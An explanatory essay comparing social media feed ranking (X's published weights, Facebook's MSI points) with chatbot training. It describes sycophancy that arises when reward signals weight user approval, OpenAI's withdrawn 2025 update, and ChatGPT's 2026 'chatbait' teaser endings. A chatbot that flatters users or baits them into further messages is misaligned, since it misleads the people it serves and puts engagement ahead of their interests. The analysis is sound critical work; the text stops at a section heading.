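# Social media engagement optimization as a precedent for conversational AI

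## How feeds are ranked and how chatbots are trained

Engagement optimization is the practice of adjusting a product so that people use it more, as measured by clicks, likes, comments, viewing time, messages sent or days active. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Twitter (now X) and other social media companies have built their services around it for about fifteen years. Critics blame it for polarizing politics, amplifying outrage and harming teenagers, though researchers still disagree about how much of this is true.

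Chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer messages in ordinary language, have revived the argument over engagement optimization. Like social media companies, the companies behind chatbots count how often people come back, and some now sell advertising. Some observers therefore expect chatbots to repeat the course of social media. Others think the comparison overstates the danger, and still others expect chatbots to pose a different and larger risk than feeds did. Much of the disagreement is about how the two systems work, because a feed picks from posts that people have already written, while a chatbot writes its own replies.

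### How a feed orders posts

A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a user sees on opening an app. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so software scores them separately for each user and orders them by score. The best-documented ranking system is that of X, which has published much of its code. The notes to the May 2026 release describe the steps (X, 2026).

The software first gathers candidate posts, some from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and the rest from a search of everyone else's. For the search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that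 X released in August 2026, a few thousand candidates are scored, 50 are kept and 35 reach the screen. The software keeps 15 spares because a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts removes some.

Next comes prediction. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by the AI company xAI. From what the user has liked, answered and shared before, the network estimates how likely this user is to take each of a set of actions on each candidate post. The May notes list fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The August code has about sixty predictions, including some durations, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

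score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

X gives positive weights to actions it takes as a good sign and negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. The software then sorts the posts by score, highest first. According to an attendee's notes, Facebook described its own ranking to publishers in much the same terms in a January 2018 webinar, listing inventory, signals, predictions and score.

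The network learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights and the list of actions to predict. Anything missing from that list has no direct influence on the order of posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) call this engagement-based ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. It relies on revealed preference, meaning that it treats a click or a reply as evidence that the user wanted to see the post. This can differ from stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.

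### A worked example

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists X's August 2026 weights, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code, gives the August weight for a tap on "not interested" as −43.2 in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. Suppose the software has to order two posts for one user. Post A is a photograph of a mountain lake, and Post B is a question about whether the city should close a shopping street to cars. The probabilities below are invented, and the sum leaves out the other fifty-odd predictions.

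| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Adds to A | Probability, post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1000 | 5% | 0.0250 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 6% | 0.3000 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.2% | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.3% | −0.1296 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.0234 | 0.02% | −0.0468 |
| Score | | | 0.1034 | | 0.1886 |

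Post B ranks first because of the reply term, although the user is four times as likely to like post A and three times as likely to dismiss post B. The order is also sensitive to the predicted chance of a report. If that chance rose from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for post B, post B's score would drop to 0.0014 and post A would rank first by a wide margin.

X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies by 0.75 the score of any post from an account the user does not follow, which would lower B to 0.141, still ahead of A. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third, so B would fall behind A if it were its author's third post in the list. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts can rise from 5 to 20, which would raise B to 1.09.

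The weights apply to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to counts of likes or reports. They are often misread as points for past actions. Social Media Today, for instance, reported them as points per action, and a claim went around that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights are also partly a correction for frequency, because people report posts so rarely that a small weight on reports would never affect the order.

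### What companies have asked the software to predict

The calculations used to rank feeds have changed less over the years than the measures they optimize. Early systems relied on clicks, which favored misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012, YouTube switched its recommendations from clicks to watch time, the minutes people spend viewing. A 2016 paper by the YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin describes a ranking model that estimates the expected watch time for each candidate video. By this measure, a video that 10% of users open and abandon after one minute scores 0.1 minutes per showing, while one that 4% open and watch for ten minutes scores 0.4. Facebook acted against clickbait headlines in 2014. In 2017, according to Digital Trends, it began giving emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" more weight than likes because it considered them a stronger sign of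 interest.

Facebook's largest change of target came in 2018. Users had commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and Rachel Metz of CNN, working from internal documents, dates the company's plan for a new metric to that December. Facebook called it "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published the point values in The Wall Street Journal:

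- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation
- 30 points for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP

Multipliers then raised or lowered the total depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a post with 200 likes and 2 significant comments earned 260 points, and a post with 20 likes and 15 such comments earned 470. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter article also based on leaked documents, gives a finer scale for comments, from 15 to 30 points depending on length. According to the article, Facebook had cut emoji reactions to between 0 and 2 points by September 2020.

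These points measured interactions that had already happened, and Facebook ranked posts to produce as many points as it could. One component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore appear near the top of a user's feed partly because strangers were likely to respond to it later.

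Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected time on the site to fall. According to memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, the company also feared that people who interacted less would eventually leave. In tests that August, time spent did fall, comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The company's own data scientists soon warned about the effect on political posts.

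Short video made viewing time central to ranking again. An app like TikTok plays one clip after another without waiting for a click, so it can measure how long a user watches each one. According to a December 2021 report that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch and whether the user would like or comment.

Twitter's ranking system was still closer to Facebook's 2018 system when Twitter first published ranking code, in March 2023. In the weights that the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found in the code, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered was worth 75 retweets. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes Allen's remark that this weighting was very similar to Facebook's Meaningful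 Social Interactions (MSI) metric. Platforms change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, and Twitter had already revised its published file once.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) recorded that X released a rebuilt system on January 20, 2026. The release left out the weights, which would show how much a reply counted relative to a like. Researchers told Engadget, for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the release was of little use for understanding the feed. X published the weights on August 13, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces. By Mick's reading, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72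 in early December, and the weight for a like is now 0.708. The new "not interested" weight alone would lower post B's score by another 0.038. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which would remove those posts' reply points, but could not confirm that X applies the penalty, because one switch is missing from the public code. Outsiders also cannot check that X runs exactly what it publishes.

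### How a company trains a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. After this training, the model can continue a passage but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Later stages, called post-training, give it a particular manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training software rates each response, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

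The ratings come from reward signals, which are numbers that score a reply. OpenAI says its signals try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. Much as in a feed, the result depends on how heavily each signal is weighted. For example, if a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan, a frank reply might score 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. (These figures are invented, and so is the assumption that the signals simply add up; OpenAI names its signals but doesn't give their weights.) If correctness counts for 80% and approval for 20%, the frank reply scores 0.82 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights are 40% and 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.66, and training pushes the model toward flattery. Researchers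 call it sycophancy when a model flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

Chatbot training resembles feed ranking only in part. X's software applies its weights every time it scores posts, so an engineer who edits one number changes what people see almost immediately. Reward signals shape a chatbot earlier, during training, and their influence is spread across the model's billions of internal values, so there is no short table of weights to inspect. A feed's scores are also personalized from the start, whereas post-training usually produces one model for everyone, which adapts to each user through the conversation and any stored memory of earlier ones.

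### A/B tests and the return rate

Social media and chatbot companies usually use A/B tests to find out whether a new version of a product is better than the old one. They give the two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what the groups do. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in behavior almost certainly comes from the product. Suppose 40% of 100,000 users come back the next day with version A, and 41% of another 100,000 with version B. The gap is more than four times the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to luck. A company can thus detect changes too small for any individual user to notice.

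An A/B test can only show differences in what it measures. For new ChatGPT models, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side replies people prefer, and usage patterns. Milli and colleagues note that social media companies use A/B tests to find the ranking algorithms that retain users best. Experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. Such tests can show that people used one version more, but finding out whether they were glad of it afterwards requires a separate measurement. A two-week test also cannot detect an effect that takes a year to appear.

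The return rate is the share of users who come back within a set period, usually a day or a week. Companies watch it closely because small differences compound. If a fixed share of users returns each week and those who miss a week never come back, the average user stays for 10 weeks at a return rate of 90% and 20 weeks at 95%. That increase of five percentage points doubles the time in which the company can show the user advertisements or charge a subscription. Real users lapse and reappear, which complicates the calculation, but a higher return rate still means users stay longer. Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from advertisers paying for users' attention. In one of its internal training videos, an employee gave the commercial reason for not filling the feed with too much video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

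## The view that chatbots are repeating the course of social media

Some people who have worked in the industry think chatbot companies have already begun to follow Facebook's course. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over this in February 2026, and Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom made a related complaint in May 2025. In *Chatbots Are Repeating Social Media's Harms*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, host Paris Marx and Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku discuss the same pattern, which they think is unfolding faster than it did with social media.

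Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A company that needs to grow picks a measure of use, such as how many people open the product each day, and judges its own work by it.
2. Whatever holds attention raises that measure, including things that do users no good, so the product drifts toward them.
3. The company comes to depend on advertising, which pays it for the same attention.
4. Promises the company made earlier now cost it money, and it weakens or drops them.

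Nobody in this account has to mean any harm. Facebook presented even its 2018 change of ranking as good for users.

The premises can also hold independently. A company funded by subscriptions gains when customers keep coming back, so its product could drift toward whatever holds attention even without advertising. Advertising matters to the argument mainly because it would explain why a company carries on after learning of the harm.

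### Zoë Hitzig's resignation essay

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. Hitzig left the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. Over two years, she had guided early safety policies and helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, but she had come to believe the company no longer asked the questions she had joined to help answer.

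Hitzig worries about the material that ads in ChatGPT could draw on. For several years people have told the chatbot about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God and the afterlife, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She calls the result an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She argues that advertising built on it could manipulate people in ways that nobody has the tools to understand, let alone prevent. She does not think ads themselves are unethical, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

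OpenAI already chooses ads using the current conversation and, for users who have ad personalization switched on, their past chats and stored memories, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Advertisers do not see the chats, and during its test of ads OpenAI keeps them out of conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

OpenAI also promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT writes. Hitzig expects the first ads to follow those rules but doubts that later ones will, because the company is building a business with strong incentives to override them. Her forecast is hard to check early on, since both she and someone who trusted OpenAI would expect the ads to follow the rules for the first year.

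She suspects that the erosion has begun. By her account, OpenAI's principles forbid optimizing engagement solely to make more money from ads, yet press reports indicate that the company already optimizes for the number of daily users. She thinks it probably does so by making the model more flattering. This is the weakest part of the essay, because the reports do not show that OpenAI broke its rule. The word "solely" means the company may still pursue daily users for other reasons. The link to flattery is also her inference.

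Hitzig argues that many people wrongly see only two ways to fund AI: charging prices that only the wealthy can afford, or accepting ads that exploit people's fears and desires. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude cost $200 to $250 a month, more than ten times the price of a standard Netflix plan. She proposes three alternatives.

One is a cross-subsidy. A business that uses AI on a large scale for work its employees once did, such as a property website that has AI write its listings, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Phone carriers in the United States pay into a similar fund for rural and low-income households, and many states add a charge to electricity bills to help poorer customers. But governments impose those charges on every company in the market, while a chatbot company that introduced a surcharge alone would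 risk losing business customers to rivals.

Her next proposal accepts advertising but places it under a board with binding powers. Independent experts and user representatives would decide which conversational data the company could use to target ads, which policy changes count as material and what the company must tell its users. Hitzig points to German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content Meta has to follow. She acknowledges that critics question how effective the Oversight Board is.

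She also suggests handing users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, works this way for health records. Its members decide case by case whether to share their data with researchers, and an ethics board they elect reviews the requests. Chat data is harder to keep from a company, because the company has to process each message to answer it. A trust could stop the company from mining old conversations for ads but would have less control over the conversation in progress.

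The three proposals deal with money and data. None clearly gives outsiders a say in which usage figures a company pursues or which replies it rewards in training. A chatbot that flatters people because of how its maker trains it could keep doing so under all three.

### What became of Facebook's promises

Hitzig bases her forecast on two episodes at Facebook. The company ended its public votes on policy, and it made private information public while claiming to give users more control.

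The votes began after users protested against new terms of service in February 2009. Facebook (2009) responded by promising them a vote on its governing documents, with conditions that Hitzig leaves out. A result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users voted. Facebook would still decide the timing and rollout of products, so the promise gave users no vote on a new way of ranking the feed. Later policy changes went to a vote only if they drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012).

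Facebook held three votes. The figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, and *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), a notice by Facebook's communications chief, Elliot Schrage.

| Vote | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 0.32% of about 200 million users | About 75% for the new documents | Waived the 30% threshold and accepted the result |
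| June 2012 | 342,632 people, about 0.04% of users | 87% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 people, about 0.07% of users | 88% for keeping the old documents | Adopted the new ones and ended voting |

Facebook waived its turnout threshold when voters agreed with the company and applied it both times they disagreed. But so few people voted that the results are weak evidence of what most users wanted. A binding result in December 2012 would have needed more than 300 million voters, about 450 times the number who took part.

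Facebook gave reasons other than advertising for ending the votes. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (June 2012), Schrage announced a review of the process. He noted that Facebook had grown from 200 million users to more than 900 million, had listed its shares and now answered to regulators, which added a layer of accountability. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that November, he argued that the comment threshold had encouraged people to post many comments rather than good ones. However, *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reported that the same round of changes let Facebook use Instagram data for advertising. This is consistent with Hitzig's explanation but does not prove that advertising ended the votes. Facebook also already had advertising terms in 2009, when it promised the votes, which complicates the usual account of the order of events.

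Hitzig slightly overstates the record on privacy. She writes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, "found" that Facebook's changes had made private information public. In November 2011, the agency actually announced a settlement of charges. It alleged that in December 2009 Facebook had exposed information that users may have marked as private, such as their lists of friends, without warning them or asking their permission. It also alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. The agency noted in the announcement that a complaint "is not a finding or ruling" and that settling is not an admission of breaking the law.

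The FTC's allegations against Facebook match Hitzig's account in substance. Carroll notes in *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc*, a summary of the case, that Facebook had presented the 2009 changes as giving people more control. The FTC's complaint (2012) describes privacy settings that had no effect on apps installed by a user's friends. Facebook made the 2009 changes less than a year after promising users a say in its policies, which is faster than the gradual erosion Hitzig describes.

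The final settlement required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings and to submit to outside privacy audits every two years. In July 2019, the FTC (2019) announced that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. If the charges were right, Facebook broke even a legally binding promise, which raises doubts about Hitzig's proposal of a board with binding powers. Still, a board would monitor the company all year round, whereas the FTC announced its first settlement almost two years after the changes it objected to.

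### Follow-up questions and "chatbait"

NDTV's *Instagram Co-Founder Slams AI Companies For 'Juicing Engagement' Through Chatbots* reported that Systrom accused some AI companies of trying to "juice engagement" at a StartupGrind event in May 2025. He said that each time he asked a chatbot a question, it ended its answer with another small question, apparently to get him to ask one more. He thought the companies should focus on giving high-quality answers, and he compared their behavior to the "rabbit hole" that consumer internet companies had gone down.

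Follow-up questions are often useful, however. A person who asks for a week of dinner recipes will get better ones after mentioning a nut allergy. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in language models, counts only "excessive" follow-up questions as manipulative. It groups them with needlessly long answers as "interaction padding", which it likens to websites making users take extra steps for the company's benefit. Deciding how many questions are excessive is a matter of judgment, and Systrom's remarks do not settle it.

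Better evidence appeared in March 2026, when ChatGPT users on Reddit began sharing replies that ended by hinting at something the chatbot had left out. These hints became known as chatbait. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes one user who asked about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut. The reply ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" by stylists that could ruin the cut, but didn't say what it was. Other replies offered to reveal a life-changing hack or a fashion photographer's foolproof method. Some users complained that the promised information never came or did not exist.

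These endings are harder to defend than a question about allergies, because the chatbot needed no more information from the user. It could have explained the mistake with the wolf cut in one more sentence.

OpenAI had a possible motive for the teasers, since people who came back more often would be worth more to advertisers. MediaCat cites the analyst Benedict Evans, who used OpenAI's data to show that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for the teasers. MediaCat raises the possibility that nobody did, and that the system learned to produce more of them because people in tests replied more often to answers with a hook. That is a guess, but it would fit the second premise, which is about drift, better than a deliberate decision would.

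OpenAI did not answer MediaCat's questions. On March 16, nine days after the Reddit discussion, it announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". MediaCat had connected the teasers with a different model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, partly to remove "unnecessary dead ends" from conversations, so the teasers may have been an overcorrection. OpenAI has not explained what caused them.

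OpenAI's quick fix for the teasers counts somewhat against the view that chatbots are repeating the course of social media, because a company that cared only about the number of messages would have had little reason to make it. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published what happened to usage afterward, since the company sacrificed nothing by giving up the teasers if they had no effect on usage.

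People must often return to ChatGPT because they find it useful, as OpenAI says. But the return rate also includes people who come back because an earlier answer was wrong or because they are lonely.

### Which premises are open to test

The view's least doubtful premise is that chatbot companies track usage, since OpenAI acknowledges doing so. Outsiders do not know how much weight OpenAI gives those figures when it chooses between two versions of a model.

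The central question is whether features that do users no good can still improve a company's engagement figures. A company could answer this for any particular feature with an A/B test. For teasers, the test would have to measure both how often people returned and how many got what they came for. If teasers brought people back without helping them, the answer for teasers would be yes. If teasers didn't affect how often people returned, a company that watched its return rate would have no reason to keep them.

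Dependence on advertising is a financial question about how much of a company's revenue comes from ads and whether answering one more user message earns more than it costs.

The premise about broken promises will take longest to test, though anyone can compare later ads with OpenAI's rules of February 2026. Even a clear retreat from those rules would leave the cause uncertain. Comparing OpenAI with companies that sell no ads would help. Anthropic says it will never run ads in Claude, and if Claude began to flatter and tease users in the same way, advertising in Claude could not be the reason.

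## The view that the comparison overstates the danger

Some people think chatbots are safer than feeds, and that social media is therefore a poor guide to them, because people open chatbots to get something done and many pay for them directly. A second, independent argument is that feeds did less harm than their critics claim, so a repetition would be less alarming than it sounds.

OpenAI tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The reasoning is that people often open a feed with nothing particular in mind, and the feed succeeds if they stay, whereas someone who opens a chatbot usually has a specific need, such as writing a letter or identifying a rash, and would stop coming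 back if the answers were bad.

### What people bring to a chatbot

This argument requires that most people bring tasks, and the largest studies suggest that they do. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied consumer use from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the paper, which OpenAI's economists wrote with the Harvard economist David Deming. Zoë Hitzig, who later resigned over advertising, is one of the authors. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read them. Instead, the language model GPT-5 sorted messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Some of the results were:

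| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and health | 28.3% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% |

A Harvard Business Review article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts in forums such as Reddit and Quora. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. A United Nations University blog post went further, listing as a myth the idea that AI is becoming our therapist and companion.

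OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and that practical guidance, writing and information were still its most common uses. Making and analyzing images and other media was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages.

However, non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and Axios reported in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) that the work share kept falling through December 2025. Most of these personal messages are still requests for some kind of help. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of 37.5 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, found that health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day and that people wanted advice as well as facts.

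In an automated search of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought relationship advice, coaching, counseling, company or romantic role play. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Anthropic notes that it trains Claude to discourage romantic role play and that usage may be very different on apps built for companionship.

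### What independent researchers found

Companies produced all of these figures using their own categories and software. Two groups of outside researchers have asked users to donate their ChatGPT histories, and both found more personal use than the companies did.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 825,000 exchanges from 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries. A model classified each exchange by whether the user was treating ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion, and it labeled 14.2% as companion. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

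Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, gathered 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their study shares its title with the NBER paper and uses the same division of messages into asking, doing and expressing. The share of conversations that mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. OpenAI's figure for expressing was 11% of messages. Among 449 people the researchers could follow over time, typically for 20 months, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points, so the growth did not come only from new kinds of users joining.

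These figures differ from the companies' largely because the studies counted different things. OpenAI sorted messages by topic, so a request for a recipe counts as cooking even if the user treats ChatGPT as a friend. Karnam and colleagues counted the role the user gave the chatbot. They also required participants to have at least 100 conversations, which excluded casual users. Role play made up 43% of the companion exchanges, and some of it was presumably just storytelling. Human reviewers agreed with the software's choice of role only 72% of the time, so the 14.2% is a rough estimate.

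According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blogger's review of the NBER paper, OpenAI checked its classifier against human judgments of 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the human judges often disagreed. WildChat users knew that researchers would see their messages, and few used it more than a handful of times. The sample therefore probably contains few of the long, private conversations in which a chatbot becomes a confidant, so it is a weak test of whether the classifier can recognize them.

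The 1.9% figure is also a share of messages, which doesn't show how many people sent them. If 100 people each send ten messages a week, 1.9% of the total is 19 messages. Those could come from 19 people sending one each, or from two people who sent almost nothing else. The second case would be more worrying, but the percentage would be the same. The number of messages is large in either case. ChatGPT users were sending more than 18 billion a week by mid-2025, so 1.9% came to more than 340 million.

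Even so, the donated histories support the claim that people bring tasks to chatbots. One of the researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations, 100 from each country, and found that nearly all contained a request. A user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable there. Another user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. In both cases, the personal details made a specific answer possible.

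### Whether coming back shows that the chatbot helped

Users who come with a task can't always tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within seconds whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never learn whether the advice was sound, and can judge it mainly by how it felt. A return visit is therefore decent evidence that the formula was useful, but much weaker evidence that the advice was.

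Anthropic identified roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026, about 6% of its sample, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The company reported sycophancy in only 9% of them, in a passage quoted on the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2026). But the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, where users have little chance to check an answer against the facts.

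The clearest counterexample to OpenAI's argument is its own April 2025 update, which it withdrew for sycophancy. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in A/B tests had preferred that version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. If return visits indicated usefulness, as OpenAI argues, that version would have been the more useful one.

Some users complained that the less flattering GPT-5 was colder, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Outside psychiatrists had found GPT-5 better than its predecessor at recognizing mental health problems.

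User ratings do not settle the matter either, because satisfaction can differ from benefit. According to a passage from the NBER paper quoted in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, requests for information and advice scored higher than other messages, both in software estimates of satisfaction and in users' direct feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, used the label "reliance and dependency" for users who come to need the assistant in order to function well in daily life. Such users might be very satisfied, and they would keep returning.

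OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. The rise in messages is more informative, but it would occur whether people found the product useful or hard to put down.

The chatbot may also prompt some of the extra messages. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users took up at least one question or suggestion from the end of a reply grew from about 11% to almost 50%. Many of those prompts were no doubt helpful, but a long conversation is poor evidence of how much help the user originally wanted.

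How often people return to a chatbot is more informative than how many minutes they spend on a feed, because a person who gets a quick answer and leaves can still count as a success if they come back later.

### Whether subscriptions change the incentive

Unlike an advertiser, a subscriber pays the same for a short session as for a long one, and the company pays for the computing power used by each extra reply. On this argument, a company with paying customers should want to solve their problems quickly and keep them satisfied enough to renew.

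Anthropic made a similar case in February 2026 when it ruled out ads in Claude. It argued that advertising would reward time spent and frequent visits, but the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic's doubt that frequent visits are a good measure of help is in tension with OpenAI's defense.

The argument is fairly strong against the fear of endless sessions but weaker against flattery, because flattered customers may renew too. ChatGPT carried no ads when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, more than nine months before its first advertising test. It still carried none in October 2025, when a memo linked from Turley's message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. Subscriptions evidently did not stop the company from pursuing frequent use.

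Many users don't subscribe. About 70% of the participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* were on the free version, although the researchers had recruited only regular users. Axios suggested that the shift toward personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business, and the subscription argument would then apply to a smaller share of the company's income.

### The history of alarm over new media

The broadest argument is that people have feared nearly every new medium and have often been wrong. The psychologist Amy Orben traces this pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with a 1941 paper by the pediatrician Mary Preston, who judged more than half of the children she studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Few people worry about radio now. In Orben's account, a new technology alarms the public, politicians turn to scientists for answers,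 and the scientists start from scratch instead of building on what they learned about the last technology.

OpenAI (2026) made a milder version of the complaint in the report that introduced Signals, its series of usage statistics, writing that decision makers are "flooded with speculation and anecdotes". It was writing mainly about jobs and training, but the point also applies to mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases show that something can go badly wrong, but not how often it does or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

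In a sample of conversations from after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". The small percentages are little comfort, because with 800 million weekly users they came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. However, a user base that large includes many people who are unwell for other reasons, so the figures do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused.

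Signals also excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their chats used for training. Much of the alarm about social media feeds concerned teenagers, so OpenAI's usage figures cannot show whether similar fears about chatbots are justified.

Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence before acting, but they do not show that the next alarm is false. Orben does not dismiss such worries, and she argues that the cycle of alarm produces good evidence too late to guide policy.

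The argument is more persuasive about the harm that acting on a bad analogy could do. Health and wellness accounted for 10.1% of the Indian conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied and 17.3% of the Brazilian ones, and both countries have far fewer doctors per person than rich countries do. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single use in Pakistan. A limit on daily messages, modeled on proposals to curb scrolling, would also restrict these users, and a rule against personal conversations could block someone asking about a new medicine. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so how much these users would lose is uncertain. They would lose very little under a narrower rule against flattery, or against teasers like those of March 2026.

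## The view that chatbots pose a different and larger risk

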